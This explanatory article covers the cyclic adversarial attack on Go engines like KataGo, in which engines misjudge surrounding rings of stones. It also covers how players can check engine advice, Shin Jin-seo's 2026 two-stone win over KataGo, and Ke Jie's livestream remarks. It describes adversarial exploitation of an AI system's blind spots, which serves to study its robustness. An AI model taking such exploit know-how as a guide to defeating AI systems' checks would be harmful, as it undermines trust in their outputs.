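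Another participant in the thread was more concerned, and saw the repairs as patches for individual cases rather than a change in the engine's whole approach. This player wrote that the problem put "quite a new perspective" on engines' abilities and the trust people place in their results. A long reply, apparently by David Wu, offered several comparisons but did not settle the matter. One was with an amateur who practices a type of problem, does not see it again for several hundred games, and then fails to recognize it in a slightly different form. Another was with a professional who analyzes a position but forgets every previous thought after half a second. An engine similarly evaluates each position afresh, so its analysis depends heavily on the accuracy of these instant judgments.

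After the news of Pelrine's wins in February 2023, RobertJasiek argued in the Life in 19x19 thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that players want engines to understand Go as people do, but that engines have their own gaps. He suggested looking for more of these gaps in unusual rules, kos and capturing races. Another player in the thread mentioned that a 5-kyu player had reported using the attack successfully two months earlier.

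Other players tried the attack out of curiosity. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player reported beating a KataGo bot that used only 50 playouts (new visits) per move. Others mentioned attempts on the Fox server and against AI Sensei's bots. By contrast, a commenter on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* had never heard of anyone learning a strategy against KataGo except to show that it could be done. The forum reports suggest that a few people learned the attack for fun, but they do not show that it became part of ordinary play.

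Teachers still called KataGo superhuman after the discovery. In an interview with Lantz in *Go lives*, the American Go teacher and streamer Nate Morse described the engine as "100% superhuman" while discussing Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match with it. This is one teacher's opinion, but it makes sense for someone thinking about ordinary games.

### An adviser and an opponent

The same engine error can be harmless in a review and decisive in a game. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engine badly misjudges one position in 10,000 in ordinary games. If a player reviews 100 games a year, each 220 moves long, the engine misjudges about two of those 22,000 positions. Each error gives the player one piece of bad advice about a position that will probably never occur again.

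The errors would also tend to cluster, because a ring stays on the board for many moves. If each ring causes errors in 50 consecutive positions, the same error rate would affect only about one game in 2,300. At 100 games a year, the player would see one such game about every 23 years.

Now suppose the engine plays against someone who knows the attack. Again with invented numbers, this opponent reaches a suitable position in 60% of games, and the engine then makes the losing mistake in 90% of those. The share of games it loses in this way is

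$$0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.54$$

The original rate of one in 10,000 doesn't apply to this calculation because the opponent is creating these positions deliberately, and that rate measures how often they arise when nobody is trying to create them.

Studying with an engine can still be risky. A player who memorizes a faulty joseki may meet an opponent who knows the refutation and chooses that opening on purpose. The player then has the same problem as the engine, because the opponent is choosing the positions. Someone who cheats by copying an engine's moves also becomes vulnerable to the cyclic attack. But most reviews use positions from games in which neither player was trying to mislead the engine.

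### Positions that deserve a second look

The clearest warning sign is a large group that closes into a ring around enemy stones, unless the group is safe for some other reason. In another post in the OGS thread, the developer recommended thinking of the problem as the engine consistently judging the ring to be more alive than it is. This happens with either player's ring, so in a review the engine may rate a correct attack on an opponent's ring as pointless, or a necessary defense of one's own as a wasted move.

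Newer networks can make the opposite mistake and rate a living ring as dead. KataGo's developer posted results for test positions with rings that should live, where the network's estimates should all have been above 90%. The estimates varied widely, and for a time during the new training the network had "over-learned" that rings die. A player using a network trained on rings should therefore also check any ring that the engine rates as dead.

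When a player loses a ring of stones, the largest drop in the winning percentage may point to the wrong move, because KataGo's estimate often falls several moves too late. In a game that FAR AI describes, the last chance to save the ring was move 210, and the capture came at move 217. A reviewer who looks only at the drop would study a position that was already lost.

Large capturing races and kos can also be difficult for engines. Wu stresses in *Ars Technica article about go* that these problems are separate from rings, so a race between two large groups is worth checking even if neither forms a loop. Rings can also create unusual sekis, depending on the size of the eyes and which liberties the groups share. The player should count the liberties and ask what happens if either side fills a shared one. When reviewing a ko or another repeating position, the player must use the same rules as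 the game, because the gift attack showed that a ban on repetition can change which group survives.

Players have more reason to check advice from old or small networks. KataGo's developer wrote in the OGS thread that networks with fewer than 20 blocks had received no special training on blind spots. They may misjudge the flying dagger and some sharp variations that begin with a pincer, an attack on a corner stone from the side. They read basic ladders correctly but can mishandle moves that make or break a ladder from a distance. They may also have more trouble with very large groups. Otherwise, he expected small networks to be fine for kyu players and low-to-mid dan amateurs.

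The number of visits shown on the screen can also make the search look deeper than it is. KataGo's analysis mode normally spreads visits over more first moves than it would in a game, because people want to compare alternatives. In a badly misjudged position posted in the thread, the top move had received only 2.7% of 5,000 visits, or about 135. After the first move of each line, the search distributes its visits as usual.

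### Checks on the engine's answer

The most useful check is to play the line out on the board. Each time the player enters a move, the engine searches from the new position, closer to the capture or the end of the race. Entering a move also makes the engine examine it even if the policy head underrates it. In a ring position from early 2023, one KataGo network needed about 5,000 visits to find the correct move, and the next version needed about 500. The developer explained that both networks rated the move correctly after only a few visits to it, so most of the search took place before the first of those visits.

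To test whether a ring of stones is safe, the player has to choose the attacking moves. If the engine plays both sides, it may evaluate the ring as safe whichever side it is playing, so neither side attacks or defends it and the line seems to confirm the engine's first evaluation. The player should instead fill the ring's liberties one by one and see whether the engine's replies save it. A single change in the evaluation doesn't prove the result, so the player needs to continue until one group has been captured or clearly has two eyes.

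KataGo's ownership map helps players find the group in question. It shows which stones the engine predicts will survive, information that a winning percentage of 99% does not give. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu described using the map to test for the error. He made small changes to a position, such as joining or separating two stones, filling an eye or adding a liberty, and watched how the predicted ownership changed. Players can do the same. If breaking the ring changes the predicted fate of a large group, although its liberties, its eyes and the surrounding groups remain the same, the original evaluation is unreliable.

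More visits are worth trying because they take no effort and correct some errors. They don't guarantee a correct answer, since KataGo still chose losing moves with a billion visits in the hardest positions that Wang and colleagues tested.

A second engine helps only if it makes different mistakes. Let $e$ be the share of positions that the first engine misjudges, and $r$ the probability that the second is also wrong when the first is. The share of positions that both misjudge is

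$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e\,r$$

At the invented error rate of one in 10,000, two engines with independent mistakes would both be wrong in one position in 100 million. If the second engine makes every mistake that the first does, $r$ is 1, both are wrong in one position in 10,000, and the second engine's agreement adds no information. For rings, $r$ may be close to 1 among older engines, since Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo shared KataGo's misjudgment when Wu tested them.

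Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's ownership maps against Leela Zero in a sample of 50 positions. The two mostly agreed well, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.98. This agreement makes errors specific to KataGo less likely, but the check has the same limitation, since it cannot reveal errors that both engines share.

A newer KataGo network that has trained on rings is a better second opinion than another old engine, though it can still fail on new kinds of rings. In the OGS thread, the developer also shared a set of ring positions that players can load into any engine to test it. For some endgames, an exact solver is a more independent check because it calculates the best result instead of estimating it. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses such a solver to solve endgame puzzles perfectly and compares KataGo's moves with the solutions. Middle-game positions with large rings are far too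 complicated for an exact solver, but players can often count the liberties themselves.

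## What two leading professionals did and said in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He began each game with two handicap stones, a head start of about 18 points. The following month Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest engines by playing as if they were incompetent. He was apparently describing the cyclic attack, which Shin does not seem to have used or discussed.

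### Two stones and an 18-point lead

Shin chose the handicap himself. Before the match, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have given him the advantage, according to a newspaper report by Son.

The Korea Times puts the head start at 18.5 points, and an estimate based on komi is similar. If moving first is worth 6.5 points, a pass at the start loses twice that, or 13 points, because it hands the first move to the opponent. With two stones, Black has in effect moved first and White has then passed once, which gives Black 6.5 + 13 = 19.5 points.

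Before White's first move, analysis programs gave Shin a 99% chance of winning. An engine trained by self-play assumes that both players are as strong as it is, so this figure does not measure a human's chances against KataGo. In January 2018, the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reported that the Chinese engine FineArt had won 30 of 34 games against professionals who had the same two-stone handicap. Shin told Seoul Shinmun (*AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다*, 2026) that he had never won a practice game with two stones, even against weaker versions of KataGo with less time per move.

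The online Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds of overtime. KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin thought 20 seconds was enough for KataGo to find its preferred move every time.

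The organizers do not appear to have published the network's name, without which outsiders cannot tell how much it had been trained on ring positions. They also do not appear to have published its number of visits. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the engine could evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these were visits, KataGo used about 200 times as much search as Wang and colleagues estimate it needs to surpass the best human.

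Neither Shin nor the organizers appear to have publicly discussed the cyclic attack. Shin earned a bonus of 50 million won, about $36,000, for each win, so he had a reason to use any legal method that worked. He may not have expected the attack to succeed, or may have wanted to win by ordinary play.

### The first game

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo upset this plan with its second move in the first game, on July 17. It approached his stone in the upper right corner from three spaces away, farther than players normally do. The head coach of the Korean national team, commentating on television, said he had never seen the move (NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到*).

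Shin later guessed that the move had lost KataGo about a point. He still led by a wide margin, but he said the move had made a month of preparation useless. His estimated chance of winning first fell below 99% at move 76 and was in the 80s by move 90. Around move 103 he tried to separate White's center stones from those on the lower side, and the estimate turned in KataGo's favor. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right corner. Shin started a ko fight on the upper side, fell further behind and resigned after 245 moves.

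Shin still had almost two hours on his clock, and he said afterwards that he should have thought longer before attacking in the center. An unfamiliar move had hurt a human champion's play too, though less severely than ring positions hurt KataGo's. Shin also knew what had gone wrong and could change his approach for the next game, two days later.

### The second and third games

In the second game, on July 19, KataGo invaded the lower right corner early. Shin could have ended the local exchange quickly, but he chose one of the longest variations, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. After about five minutes, the two sides had played 53 moves and settled about a quarter of the board.

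Yangcheng Evening News identifies the opening as the flying dagger, on which KataGo's developers had specially trained their engine, so Shin was probably not hoping for a blunder. He knew the sequence by heart, and KataGo could no longer win back points in any region it settled. The plan depended on his memory, because a mistake in such a long sequence could have cost him much of his lead.

He then departed from his plan to avoid fights and cut White's large central group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily places the cut at move 102, other reports at move 160. KataGo's counterattack lowered his estimated chance of winning to 89% at one point, but he held on and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

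Television viewers could see the engine's estimate throughout, but Shin had to judge the position himself. He told Seoul Shinmun that he was seven or eight points ahead as the middle game ended, but didn't know it and chose an aggressive move just in case. He would have played more safely if he had known the score.

In the third game, on July 21, KataGo opened in a different part of the corner. Shin had practiced a reply that usually led to similar games and a high estimated chance of winning, but he spent 2 minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and played something else. He said he had gone down a road that KataGo probably knew and he did not, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*.

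Shin still kept the game simple. In the upper right he accepted a small loss to avoid complications. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, praised this choice. From about move 80 Shin attacked White's stones and built a large area from the upper side to the center. He counted the score several times and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Segye Ilbo reports that his estimated chance of winning stayed at 99%, while The Korea Times reports that it never fell below 95%.

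The 18.5-point start makes it possible to calculate how many points Shin lost to KataGo in each game. The last column shows this loss divided by the number of moves he played.

| Game | Final margin for Shin | Points lost from the start | Loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | −28.8 (estimate when he resigned) | 47.3 | 0.39 |
| July 19 | +4.5 | 14.0 | 0.10 |
| July 21 | +11.5 | 7.0 | 0.06 |

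If Shin had started his best game even and given up the same number of points, he would have lost by about seven. The comparison is rough, because a player protecting a lead gives up points on purpose, as he did in the upper right. It still supports his view that he could not have won an even game this way.

### "Too perfect"

After the match, Shin said that "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. This could be true because KataGo's search evaluates moves against good replies. Suppose that, from a losing position, quiet play would win 3% of games and a trap would catch a human opponent 10% of the time. A person would set the trap, but KataGo would rate it close to worthless if its own network, in the opponent's place, would avoid it.

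Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he had decided to play defensively and take advantage of KataGo's habit of always choosing its top-rated move. He thought the strategy had only partly worked in the second game but had succeeded in the third. His "too perfect" therefore describes a style that is easier to prepare for, not positions that KataGo misjudges. The first game also shows that KataGo has little need to gamble, since it overcame an 18-point deficit once the fighting started.

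Shin did not think his result compared with Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo, which came in an even game. He also said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. His two wins in three games are compatible with a true winning rate from about 9% to 99%, and his practice results suggest that the rate was nearer the bottom of that range before the match.

He said that defending would hardly be enough in an even game, and that he would have to return to his usual fighting style to create complications. He told Seoul Shinmun that winning an even game would be impossible even if all humanity made it a goal. This is a reasonable judgment about ordinary Go, but if it is meant to cover every way of playing, it conflicts with Pelrine's wins against earlier networks. In one of those wins, Pelrine had given a KataGo bot nine stones.

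### Headlines without the handicap

Some headlines about Shin's win over KataGo left out the handicap, which readers need to interpret the result. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* said that Shin had surpassed AI ten years after Lee Sedol, although the article states the handicap. International Business Times Australia's headline, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, gives only the score, and the article explains the handicap further down.

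In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opened by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That is wrong even ignoring the handicap, because Pelrine had beaten KataGo without one by early 2023. 羅 (2026), in *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*, accurately described Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game with a two-stone handicap.

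### Ke Jie's livestream

Ke Jie had more reason than most players to think engines had no weaknesses. When he faced AlphaGo in 2017, he began the first game with a corner move the program favored. DeepMind wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that he "was playing it at its own game". He lost all three games. In January 2018 FineArt gave him two stones and beat him in 77 moves, and later that year he lost to Golaxy, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI*. Other people's tests and games later indicated that both Chinese engines misjudge rings.

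By 2026 Ke Jie was no longer training with the Chinese national team. Yangcheng Evening News' *“野生”柯洁夺冠后求战* (2026) reports that livestreams and short videos took up much of his time and that he said he spent hardly any time on Go. Even so, he had just won a tournament for leading title holders with four straight wins.

The description of Ke's livestream comes from *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which a media account uploaded to the Chinese news portal ifeng on August 20. The article includes screenshots, but no recording or fuller report appears to be available. The quotations may lack context, particularly since Ke was partly joking.

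According to the article, Ke said that people could now beat the best engines because someone had found their weakness. Researchers first used a very weak program against a strong one, and then people discovered they could do the same. A person plays confusing, seemingly foolish moves, the engine follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said this worked even after giving the engine nine stones. He called it a bug and did not consider it a win by real strength.

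The weak program, the people who copied it and the nine-stone handicap in the article all match the cyclic attack and Pelrine's games, although the article doesn't mention rings or Pelrine. It also doesn't describe any game in which Ke used the method. His remarks therefore summarize other people's results and add no new evidence about whether the attack still works.

His description of the method could also mislead someone who wanted to try it. The attacker's moves look foolish but follow a plan, and several players who knew the plan still had trouble carrying it out.

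Ke said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness in 2017. Nobody has tested this claim, and AlphaGo no longer plays, as Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착* points out. AlphaGo may well have misjudged rings, as copies of its successor AlphaZero did, but without retraining, the cyclic-adversary rarely beat the two copies it played. Ke would have had three games to make the attack work against a program he could not practice on. Knowing about the weakness might have given him a chance, but it would hardly have guaranteed a win.

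According to the article, the discovery shook him. He had once called AlphaGo too perfect, without any flaw, and doubted that he could beat it even with a three-stone handicap. Now he asked whether AI was really all-powerful, or a god. He had based his earlier belief on the engine's strength in ordinary games, which the discovery does not reduce.

### When an engine leaves a group undefended

According to Yangcheng Evening News, when an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its own unsettled groups undefended, its human opponent is almost certain that the engine has already found an answer. People therefore tend to avoid fights and try to keep whatever lead the handicap gave them.

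Shin's first game shows why this caution makes sense. He attacked a White group in the center, KataGo rescued it, and he lost his advantage. In the second game, he took time to read out a fight himself and gained from it. His caution was a good general rule, but he could still do better than the rule by checking a particular position.

The cyclic attack depends on ignoring the same rule, because a player who assumes that KataGo must have an answer will stop attacking a ring that is about to die.

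Shin's approach suited an opponent he expected to be stronger almost everywhere. He reduced the number of difficult decisions by relying on memory in the second game and playing simply in the third. Neither game tested KataGo on the positions Ke was talking about, so Shin's respect for its strength is not evidence that the weakness is gone.

His use of a memorized opening also tests engine advice only weakly. Professionals learn such sequences largely from engines, and KataGo would not have punished an error if it misjudged the line the same way those engines did. The game does show that engine study can help against an engine, at least with a head start of 18 points.

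Shin told Seoul Shinmun that most top players have memorized the moves engines recommend, and that success depends on understanding those moves well enough to develop one's own game. He still uses engines to study his opponents and find his own mistakes. Ke's reported remarks were about beating an engine, and it is unclear from the article whether the discovery changed how he studies with one.
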